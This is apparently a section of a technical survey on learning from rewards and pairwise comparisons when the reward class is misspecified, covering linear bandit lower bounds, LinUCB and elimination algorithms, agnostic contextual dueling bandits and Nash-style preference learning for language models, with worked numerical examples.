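| Arms (k) | Hidden lead (Δ) | Average number of arms tried |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.75 | 5,000 |
| 1 million | 0.61 | 500,000 |
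| 1 billion | 0.50 | 500 million |
| 1 trillion | 0.43 | 500 billion |

Lattimore and colleagues turn this into a lower bound on regret of

ε·√((d − 1)/(8·log k))·min(T, (k − 1)/2).

The proof slightly overstates the constant. If T is half of k, for example, the learner has an even chance of finding the hidden arm within T rounds, so the correct constant is about three quarters of the stated one.

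The bound exceeds ε per round only if d is greater than about 8·log k. The number of arms must also be greater than d, since d weights could otherwise match all the rewards exactly. T must not be much larger than k, because a learner with enough rounds can try every arm and then play the best one. For text, T is always far smaller than the number of possible responses. The large number of responses does not weaken the bound through log k, because the hard arms could be a small subset of them.

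### The best a linear learner can guarantee

A learner that accepts a loss of order ε√d needs to try only a few arms. Lattimore and colleagues choose a small set of arms with widely spread features, weight them, and fit a linear reward by least squares. A 1960 theorem by Kiefer and Wolfowitz on experimental design limits how much the errors on these arms can distort the prediction for any other arm. About 4d·log(log d) + 16 arms are enough to keep the distortion below ε√(2d). The arm with the highest predicted reward is then within 2ε(1 + √(2d)) of the best.

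With 20 features and ε = 0.01, the learner tries about 104 arms and loses at most 0.15. With 4,096 features and ε = 0.1, the bound on the loss is 18, which is useless if rewards lie between 0 and 1. Reducing ε to 0.001 lowers the bound to 0.18.

In ordinary regression, where the test data come from the same distribution as the training data, ε is not multiplied by √d. Here the learner must predict the reward of whichever arm looks best, which is a form of distribution shift. Guaranteeing a loss close to ε can be infeasible. With 4,096 features, some problems require trying more than 10^55 arms to guarantee a loss below 2ε.

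For noisy rewards, Lattimore and colleagues use an algorithm called phased elimination. In each phase, it plays a widely spread subset of the remaining arms, refits the reward and drops the arms whose predictions are clearly behind. Each phase is about twice as long as the one before. The regret is at most of order

√(dT·log(kT)) + ε√d·T·log T.

The last logarithm appears because in every phase the learner may drop the best remaining arm and keep one that is worse by about ε√d. A learner that is given ε can avoid this by dropping arms more cautiously. The ε term matches the lower bound up to logarithms when k is comparable to T.

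Elimination is hard to extend to problems where the available arms change between rounds, as responses change with the prompt. The usual algorithm for these problems is LinUCB, also called OFUL, which plays the arm with the highest sum of predicted reward and uncertainty bonus. Lattimore and colleagues show that even a tiny ε can make it choose poor arms.

Their example has two features, and the linear part of the reward has weights (0.5, −0.5). During the first half of the rounds, the learner has only one arm, with features (ε, 0) in odd rounds and (0, ε) in even rounds. The linear part gives these arms rewards of ε/2 and −ε/2, but errors of −ε and ε reverse the signs. The fitted weights therefore approach (−0.5, 0.5). In the second half, the learner can play an arm with features (2, 1) and a reward of 0.5, or an arm with a reward of 0. It predicts −0.5 for the first arm, so it plays the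 second every time. With ε = 0.01 and 100 million rounds, it loses 25 million in reward, 25 times what it would lose at ε per round.

LinUCB can fail here because small features turn a small error in the reward into a large error in the weights. Lattimore and colleagues fix this by adding an extra bonus proportional to ε, which the algorithm must know. This reduces the regret to order d√T + ε√d·T, up to logarithmic factors.

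### The same limits with comparisons

All of these results are for numerical rewards. The lower bound also holds for comparisons, by an argument that none of these papers makes. A learner who sees exact rewards can simulate a Bradley–Terry label for any two arms by computing the win probability from their rewards and flipping a coin with that probability. It can therefore run any algorithm designed for comparisons. If such an algorithm could find the hidden arm after trying fewer arms than the lower bound requires, the learner with exact rewards could too, which would contradict the bound.

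The argument works only if the lower bound holds for learners that receive exact rewards. It does, because the search problem of Lattimore and colleagues has no noise. Their regret bound allows noise but does not depend on it, since the proof uses only the fact that the learner cannot tell the untried arms apart until it tries the hidden one.

Each comparison tries two arms, so the hidden arm first appears after about k/4 comparisons on average instead of k/2 plays. A common measure of regret for comparisons is the best reward minus the average reward of the two arms. By that measure, every comparison before the hidden arm appears adds the full lead Δ to the regret.

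Actual comparisons are less informative than exact rewards, so the search takes even longer. With a million arms and ε = 0.1, the hidden arm leads by 0.61 and wins only 65% of its comparisons. About 22 comparisons would be needed to raise the expected log-likelihood ratio in its favour by 1, so the learner would have to compare each arm many times.

The guarantee for small sets of arms also holds for comparisons, with larger constants. The learner compares each arm in the widely spread set with the same reference arm and converts the win rates to log-odds, which estimate the reward differences. A linear reward can be wrong about these differences by up to 2ε. The theorem of Lattimore and colleagues allows for measurement errors, so if each estimate is within e of the true difference, the error for any arm is at most 2ε + (2ε + e)·√(2d). However, for reward differences up to 1, a standard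 error of 0.01 can take about 51,000 comparisons per arm, or about five million for 104 arms.

When the reward class is right, learning from comparisons need not be much worse than learning from numerical rewards. In *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*, Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026) prove a regret bound for general reward classes, assuming the Bradley–Terry model and realizability. The bound's main term grows like √T, and the large factor κ appears only in a lower-order term.

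The algorithm chooses both arms together to maximize the sum of their fitted rewards plus a bonus. The bonus is the largest disagreement, within a likelihood confidence set, about the difference between the two arms' rewards. It is zero when an arm is compared with itself, so it favours comparing different arms. This avoids the useless comparisons of a response with itself that the optimistic learner kept making in the three-response example. But the confidence set still relies on realizability, and the bonus measures disagreement only among rewards in the class.

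### When the cost disappears

The hidden arm is hard to find because its advantage over the other arms is small relative to ε√d. If the advantage is larger, the features become useful again. Zhang, He and colleagues (2023), in *On the Interplay Between Misspecification and Sub-optimality Gap in Linear Contextual Bandits*, assume that every suboptimal arm's reward is at least Δ below that of the best arm available in that round. If ε is below about Δ/√d, up to logarithmic factors, their algorithm has regret of order d²/Δ with high probability, regardless of the number of rounds.

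The algorithm is OFUL with one change. It uses a round's observation for fitting only if its uncertainty about the chosen arm was above a threshold of about Δ/√d. Three steps explain why this works:

- Each observation the algorithm keeps reduces the uncertainty, so it keeps only about d²/Δ² of them.
- The contribution of misspecification to the confidence radius grows with the square root of the number of observations kept. It is therefore about ε·d/Δ, which is at most √d if ε is below Δ/√d. This is no larger than the contribution of noise.
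- In the remaining rounds the total error is below Δ, so the chosen arm must be the best one.

Above the threshold, the hidden-arm construction applies. Zhang and colleagues prove that if ε is at least 3Δ·√(8·log(k)/(d − 1)), regret can be of order Δ·T while T is smaller than the number of arms. Once T reaches that number, no algorithm with sublinear regret can guarantee better performance than a learner that ignores the features, up to logarithmic factors.

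The experiments tested several algorithms on 100 arms with d = 16 features, ε = 0.02 and a gap Δ of about 0.18, so Δ/√d was about 0.045. The table gives averages over eight runs of 10,000 rounds.

| Algorithm | Total regret | Regret in the last 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| OFUL | 405 | 4.9 |
| OFUL with a threshold of 0.05 | 236 | 0 |
| OFUL with a threshold of 0.13 | 1,790 | 174 |
| LinUCB with the extra bonus for ε | 433 | 1.8 |
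| Linearity test of Ghosh and colleagues | 832 | 43 |
| SupLinUCB | 748 | 0 |

SupLinUCB, an older algorithm, works through the thresholds 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Zhang and colleagues prove that it achieves the same order of regret without knowing Δ or ε, but its constants are larger because it spends many rounds on thresholds that are too high.

A second experiment shows roughly how large ε can be for real features. The task was to pick out the cat, given one photograph of a cat and one of a dog, using 512 features from a frozen image network. A linear fit to the labels 0 and 1 was within 0.1 of the correct label for only 26% of 25,000 photographs, and its error exceeded 0.5 for about one in six. Zhang and colleagues created problems with a small ε by discarding photographs whose error exceeded a set limit. With a limit of 0.1, SupLinUCB's regret stopped growing. With a limit of 0.5, their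 own algorithm did clearly worse whatever threshold they used.

The gap condition rarely holds for text. Changing one word in the best response often gives another that is almost as good, so the gap Δ may be close to zero. Even with a gap of 0.1, a reward head with 4,096 features would need ε below about 0.0016.

The gap-adjusted condition of Liu and colleagues limits each arm's error to ρ times the gap between its reward and the best reward, and does not require a minimum gap. The misspecification part of the regret is then a fraction of the total regret, and if that fraction is below 1, the remaining terms bound the total. Their analysis of LinUCB requires ρ to be of order 1/(d·√(log T)), while order 1/√d is enough for phased elimination.

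The hidden-arm construction shows that this limit cannot be much looser. Every suboptimal arm in it has gap Δ. The linear reward is exact at the best arm and off by at most γΔ elsewhere, so it satisfies the gap-adjusted condition with ρ = γ. For 4,096 features and a million arms, γ is 0.16, so a learner can fail even though every error is less than a sixth of Δ. Errors that shrink near the best arm are therefore harmless only if, as a fraction of the gap, they are also small relative to 1/√d, up to logarithmic factors.

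These thresholds describe the worst case, and some problems with a large ε are easy. *Bad Values but Good Behavior* (Banerjee and Gopalan, 2024) gives an example with two arms whose single features are 3 and 1. The class can only assign rewards of the form (3θ, θ), but the true rewards are 20 and 18, so ε is 8.5 and the gap is only 2. Fitting the first arm alone gives θ = 6.7, and fitting the second alone gives θ = 18. Any mixture of plays gives a positive θ between these values, so the learner always correctly ranks the first arm higher.

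If the true rewards were 18 and 20 instead, θ would lie between 6 and 20, and the learner would always prefer the worse arm. The value of ε would be similar, at 10.5. If the learner saw comparisons, neither case would count as misspecified, because only the difference in reward, 2θ, matters, and it can take any value.

Banerjee and Gopalan prove that LinUCB has regret of order √T if every weighting of the arms gives a fit that ranks the best arm first. The same holds for an algorithm that plays the arm with the highest fitted reward except for occasional random plays. The condition can be checked by exactly fitting every set of d arms that determines the weights, where d is the number of features. The three-response example fails the analogous check for comparisons, because fitting only responses 1 and 3 ranks the best response last. The check requires the true rewards, and for 100 arms with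 16 features it can involve more than 10^18 sets.

### When ε is unknown

Phased elimination works without knowledge of ε, but it requires a fixed set of arms. Lattimore and colleagues left open the problem of handling an unknown ε when the set changes. *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits* solves it with an algorithm whose regret is of order d√T + ε√d·T, up to logarithms, even with infinitely many arms. Misspecification therefore adds no more regret, up to logarithms, than it would if ε were known. A master algorithm combines several learners, each tuned to a different guess for ε, and gives more rounds to those that do well.

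The algorithm fits rewards with online regression, which has to predict accurately on any sequence of observations. *Tractable contextual bandits beyond realizability* (2020) uses offline regression, which fits stored data, and adds constraints on the fit. *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits with Offline Regression Oracles* adapts to an unknown misspecification level ε using offline regression, a more standard tool.

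These methods can use nonlinear reward classes, but the loss from misspecification then depends on the number of arms. For a general class and k arms, a 2020 algorithm by Foster and Rakhlin has a misspecification loss of order ε√k per round. This is about 3ε for choosing among ten news articles, which is reasonable, but it is 100ε for 10,000 arms and meaningless for all possible responses to a prompt. For a linear class with d features, √d replaces √k. With 4,096 features, √d is 64, which is still large but does not grow with the number of responses.

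A learner could also keep k small by drawing a few candidates from the reference policy and choosing among them. With 16 candidates, the loss would be about 4ε per round, up to constants. But the regret would then be relative only to the best of those 16, which would usually not include a good response that the reference policy rarely produces. Agnostic methods avoid ε by competing with the best policy in a class.

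### Imperfect comparisons from several sources

*Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) proves a regret bound directly for comparison feedback. In each of T rounds, M sources, which might be annotators, experts or reward models, each compare the learner's output with that of a fixed reference policy and give a label. A source's probability of preferring the learner's output may differ from an ideal judge's, but for each source these differences add up to at most ω over all the rounds. Regret is the shortfall in the learner's win rate against the reference policy, as scored by the ideal judge.

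The algorithm's regret is of order √(T/M) + ω, ignoring factors for the complexity of the class and for learning how actions change the environment. Up to logarithmic factors, no algorithm can achieve regret below the larger of √(T/M) and ω. With T = 10,000 rounds and M = 4 sources, √(T/M) is 50. Additional sources then reduce the regret by averaging out noise if ω is well below 50, but hardly help if ω is well above it.

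A learner that treats the labels as unbiased can do much worse because its confidence set, like LinUCB's in the two-feature example, allows for noise but not for bias. Shi and colleagues construct a case where its regret is of order ω√T, up to a maximum of T. For ω = 20 this is 2,000, compared with 70 for their algorithm. Their algorithm gives less weight to comparisons it was very uncertain about when it made them, since a biased label would do the most damage where few other observations could correct it.

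The quantity ω measures errors in the labels, and Shi and colleagues assume that the class contains the ideal judge's reward. The misspecification level ε instead measures errors in the class when the labels are right. It is the largest error on any one response, whereas ω is a total over all rounds. A persistent bias therefore makes ω grow in proportion to T. For example, a source that is wrong by 0.05 about the same pair in every round adds 500 to ω over 10,000 rounds.

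It is possible to turn a misspecified class into a problem of this kind, although Shi and colleagues do not do so. Treat the closest reward in the class as the ideal judge and the real annotators as imperfect sources. A reward error of ε changes win probabilities by at most ε/2, so ω is at most εT/2. For linear rewards over single responses, their bound then gives regret of order

d·√(T/M) + d·εT/2,

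and returning to the true preferences adds at most εT. With 20 features and ε = 0.01, misspecification costs about 0.11 in win rate per round, apart from constants and logarithms.

The factor d is probably larger than necessary. Zhang and colleagues point out that the same conversion for numerical rewards gives a bound that is too large by a factor of √d. The algorithm also needs an upper limit on ω in advance, and the guarantee fails if that limit is too low. Hiring more annotators would not reduce the misspecification term, because even annotators who all judge by the true reward would differ from the closest reward in the class in the same way.

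## Agnostic dueling bandits: competing with the best policy instead of assuming a reward

When the reward class is misspecified, the online learners above can lose an amount proportional to ε in every round. A learner can avoid this term by fitting no reward and competing only with the best policy in a chosen class. Theorists call such a guarantee agnostic because it does not assume that the class contains the truth.

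The dueling bandit is the usual setting for comparison feedback. In each round, the learner sees a context, such as a prompt, picks two of K options and observes which one wins. A policy is a rule that picks one option for each context.

### A benchmark that always exists

"Best policy" has no obvious meaning when only comparisons are available. Earlier work usually assumed a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other option more than half the time, but one may not exist. For example, if a beats b 90% of the time, b beats c 60% of the time, and c beats a 60% of the time, then every option loses to another more than half the time.

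Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015), in *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, solve this by allowing random choices. Their von Neumann winner is a randomized policy that no policy in the class beats more than half the time. In the example, it picks a and b one sixth of the time each and c two thirds of the time. Its win rate against a is 1/6 · 0.5 + 1/6 · 0.1 + 2/3 · 0.6 = 0.5, counting a duel of a with itself as half a win. Its win rates against b and c are also 0.5.

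A von Neumann winner exists for any preferences. When two players each choose an option and the options duel, they are playing a symmetric zero-sum game. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, each player has a randomized strategy that guarantees at least an even chance of winning, and this strategy is a von Neumann winner. With contexts, the same argument applies with policies as the options.

The Borda winner, the option that wins most often against a random opponent, also always exists, but duplicates can change it. In the example, the Borda winner is a, but it becomes b if the list contains five copies of c, because b beats c. Adding copies does not affect the von Neumann winner, which matters because a large policy class may contain many policies that behave identically.

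Dudík and colleagues define regret using margins, where a margin is the probability of winning a duel minus the probability of losing it. A fixed policy's score in each round is the average margin by which its choice would beat the learner's two picks. Regret is the highest total score that any policy achieves over all rounds. An average regret of 0.1 per round means that the policy with the highest total would win 55% of duels against the learner's picks.

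### Sparring

Dudík and colleagues run two copies of an existing bandit algorithm, Exp4.P, against each other. Each copy keeps a weight for every policy in the class. A round works as follows:

- Both copies see the context. Each adds up the weights of the policies that recommend each option and draws an option at random, mostly in proportion to these totals.
- The two chosen options meet in a duel. The winning copy receives +1 and the other −1.
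- Each copy divides its payoff by the probability with which it chose its option. This makes the estimated payoffs right on average, even though the copy never sees how its other options would have done.
- Each copy raises the weights of policies that recommended an option with a high estimated payoff and lowers the weights of those that recommended an option with a low one.

Suppose each copy's total payoff is within R of what any fixed policy would have earned against the other copy's picks. The two copies' payoffs sum to zero, so a fixed policy's margins against the two sets of picks add up to at most 2R. Regret against that policy is the average of the two margins, so it is at most R. Saha and Gaillard (2022), in *Versatile Dueling Bandits*, show that the pair's expected regret is exactly half the sum of the two copies' expected regrets.

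With N policies, K options and T rounds, the regret is of order √(KT·log(N/δ)) with probability 1 − δ. Ignoring constants, this is about 20,000, or 0.02 per round, for 16 options, ten billion policies and a million rounds. The bound for Exp4.P has a constant of 12, which raises the guaranteed regret to about 0.25 per round. At that level, the best policy could still win 62% of duels against the learner, so a strong guarantee takes many more rounds.

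The bound has no ε, and the learner has no misspecification level to adapt to, because the algorithm never predicts a reward or a win probability. It only credits policies for recommending options that won. This works whatever produced the wins, even if the preferences are cyclic or an adversary changes them from round to round. After m rounds, averaging the first copy's policy weights gives a randomized policy that no policy in the class beats by more than order √(K·log(N/δ)/m).

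The obstacle is running time. Squaring the number of policies, from 10^10 to 10^20, raises the regret bound by a factor of only about 1.4, but each copy would then have to store and update 10^20 weights. The bound also grows with √K, where K is the number of options, so for text the learner would again have to choose among a few sampled candidates.

### The obstacle to an efficient algorithm

A large policy class is usually manageable if a program can search it without listing every policy. Theorists model such a program as an oracle that takes a list of contexts, with a loss for each option in each context, and returns the policy with the lowest total loss, which is roughly what training a classifier does.

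Dudík and colleagues give two algorithms that use an oracle. Both first compare random pairs for m rounds, then use the results to estimate how often any policy beats any other and compute an approximate von Neumann winner. Each exploration round can add a constant amount of regret, and the estimation error adds about K·√(log N/m) to the regret of every later round. The best choice of m gives regret of order K^(2/3)·T^(2/3)·(log N)^(1/3). In the example with ten billion policies, this is about 180,000, nine times the corresponding figure for sparring. The simpler algorithm's bound on oracle calls is about 360 billion, so "efficient" here means only that the computation does not grow in proportion to the number of policies.

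When contextual bandit learners see numerical rewards, oracle-based algorithms had already reached regret of order √T. Saha and Krishnamurthy (2021), in *Efficient and Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits under Realizability*, explain why the usual proof does not transfer to dueling bandits. That proof requires the learner to estimate the regret of every policy in the class to within a factor of two, plus an error of order 1/√t after t rounds.

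Their counterexample has three options and no contexts. Option a always beats b and ties with c, and b beats c by a small margin. The learner should play a, but the proof also requires a good estimate of c's regret, which is the margin by which b beats c. The learner can estimate that margin only by dueling b against c, and each such duel adds half a unit of regret, because a would have beaten b.

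Suppose T is a million rounds and the learner must tell a margin of 0.001 from one of 0.008. The learner needs about 20,000 duels just to bring the standard error down to the difference, 0.007. If T is 100 million, the required precision is ten times finer, which takes about two million duels. The share of rounds spent on b stays at about 2%, so regret grows in proportion to T.

This rules out a proof strategy but not every efficient algorithm. Sparring does well in the example without ever learning how bad c is. Saha and Krishnamurthy call their result a weak form of hardness and leave open whether an efficient agnostic algorithm exists.

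A recent result on ordinary contextual bandits suggests a way around the barrier. *Near-Optimal Regret for Oracle-Efficient Adversarial Contextual Bandits* (Banihashem and Hajiaghayi, 2026) proves regret of order √(KT·log N), up to logarithms in K and T, with polynomially many oracle calls. It assumes that contexts are drawn independently from a distribution the learner can also sample, and that an adversary fixes the losses before play begins. The proof tracks a single potential function from round to round and does not need accurate estimates for every policy.

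As stated, the theorem does not cover sparring, because each copy's losses depend on what the other copy has learned from past play. The proof appears to extend to this case, though the paper does not show this. Its bound for a single round holds for any loss function fixed before that round's context arrives, and the rest of the argument works for expected regret against any fixed policy. If the proof does extend, two sparring copies would have regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, using only an oracle. Those factors are large enough that, in the running example and ignoring constants, the new bound would fall below the T^(2/3) bound of Dudík and colleagues only after about 200 million rounds.

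### What realizability buys

Saha and Krishnamurthy give an efficient algorithm with √T regret, but it needs realizability. The learner has a class of functions that predict the margin between any two options in a context, and the class must contain the true function. The true function need not come from a reward, so preferences can be cyclic. In each round, the algorithm predicts all the margins by online regression. It then finds probabilities for the options such that no option is predicted to beat one drawn from these probabilities by much, while every option keeps enough probability for the learner to detect a wrong prediction. It draws both options from these probabilities and updates the regression with the result of the comparison.

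For a class of N functions, the regret is of order √(KT·log N). The benchmark is also stronger than in sparring, because it uses the best reply to the learner in each context, even if no policy in a given class would choose that reply.

If every function in the class is wrong by up to ε somewhere, the squared prediction error can grow by ε² per round. Carried through the proof, this error adds √(5K)·ε·T to the regret bound. With K = 16 options and margins wrong by 0.01, the added term is about 0.09 per round, however long the learner runs. Sparring's bound has no such term, and its average regret keeps falling, but that regret is measured only against the policies in its class.

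### Which newer methods still assume a class

Work on adversarial preferences has mostly kept the agnostic approach. Without contexts, Saha and Gaillard obtain regret of order √(KT) for preferences that change arbitrarily. The same algorithm's regret grows only logarithmically with T if the preferences are fixed and a Condorcet winner exists.

Tsuchiya, Ito and Luo (2026), in *From Dueling Bandits to Episodic MDPs*, let each compared pair influence what the learner faces next, as when a website's suggestions affect what a user looks for afterwards. They assume nothing about the preferences, use Borda scores as the benchmark, and prove that the best possible regret is of order T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. Their algorithm learns about each state separately and its regret bound grows with the number of states, so it would be of little use for prompts that rarely repeat.

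Language-model training has adopted the same game. *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (2024) treats alignment as a contextual dueling bandit whose goal is the von Neumann winner. In Nash learning from human feedback, two policies compete for the higher win rate, each with the usual KL penalty, and the goal is the equilibrium, a policy that neither side can improve on. The standard procedure, described in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), fits a model of pairwise preferences by maximum likelihood and then searches a policy class. This allows cyclic preferences, but a preference class that is too narrow can still distort the fit. *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (Lee, Hong and Jun, 2026) also allows cycles but requires preferences to follow a low-rank formula in known features.

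Other papers study how quickly an algorithm can find the equilibrium. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proves fast convergence without a KL penalty when some equilibrium gives every response a positive probability. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) keeps the penalty and counts the comparisons needed. It allows all policies, so it doesn't address the problem of a narrow class.

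Nan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, train the policy directly on comparisons, without a preference model. They show that INPO, an existing method of this kind, explores too little. On one problem with a KL coefficient β of 0.01, INPO has a 95% chance of making no real progress even with 900 million samples. Their method adds a second policy to find poorly explored opponents, so the number of samples needed no longer grows exponentially with 1/β. A practical version beat the other methods they tested on Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

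Their theory still assumes a form of realizability. The policy class must contain the equilibrium and the ideal next update of nearly every policy in the class. That update multiplies each response's probability by the exponential of a step size times the response's win rate against the current policy. The class must therefore be able to represent these win rates, much as the policy class in DPO must be able to represent the true reward.

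| Work | What must lie in a class | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Dudík and colleagues, sparring | Nothing | Best policy in the class |
| Saha and Gaillard | Nothing | Best single option |
| Tsuchiya and colleagues | Nothing | Best policy by Borda score |
| Saha and Krishnamurthy | Win probabilities | Best reply in each context |
| Lee and colleagues | Win probabilities | Regularized equilibrium |
| Nan and colleagues | Equilibrium and policy updates | Regularized equilibrium |

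The methods in the first three rows avoid the assumption by listing every policy, ignoring contexts, or treating each state separately, none of which is possible for a language model.

### Winning more often with less reward

An agnostic guarantee does not cover policies outside the class. Suppose three responses have true rewards of 1, 2 and 0, and the class contains only "always write response 1" and "always write response 3". A learner that always writes response 1 has zero regret, although people would prefer response 2 to it 73% of the time. A policy class that leaves out the optimal policy causes the same kind of loss in DPO.

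The other difficulty is that win rates ignore how much better the winner is. Suppose Bradley–Terry holds exactly and the class contains two policies, A and B:

| Prompts | Share | Reward of A | Reward of B | A's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 90% | 1 | 0.5 | 62% |
| Difficult | 10% | −7 | 1 | 0.03% |
| All | 100% | 0.2 | 0.55 | 56% |

A wins 56% of duels overall, so it is the von Neumann winner, and sparring will come to favour it. But B's average reward is higher by 0.35, because A's answers are far worse on the difficult prompts. Each of those duels still counts as only one loss, however large the gap in reward.

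The two rankings can be further apart when rewards have a wider range. Suppose one policy wins at least half its duels against another under Bradley–Terry. If rewards for the same prompt never differ by more than 1, its average reward can be lower than the other policy's by at most about 0.02, because σ is nearly linear over that range. If rewards can differ by 8, the gap can reach about 2.3.

The conflict in the table also depends on the narrow policy class. A policy that followed A on routine prompts and B on difficult ones would beat both and have an average reward of 1, higher than either. If the class contains a policy that writes the highest-reward response to every prompt, that policy is best by both standards.

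A learner that accounts for how much better one action is than another has to estimate rewards, so it again needs a reward class. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation*, measure regret in reward and assume both Bradley–Terry and a class that contains the true reward. Under these assumptions, the main term of their regret bound no longer grows exponentially with the range of rewards. A benchmark based on wins needs neither assumption and still makes sense when preferences are cyclic.
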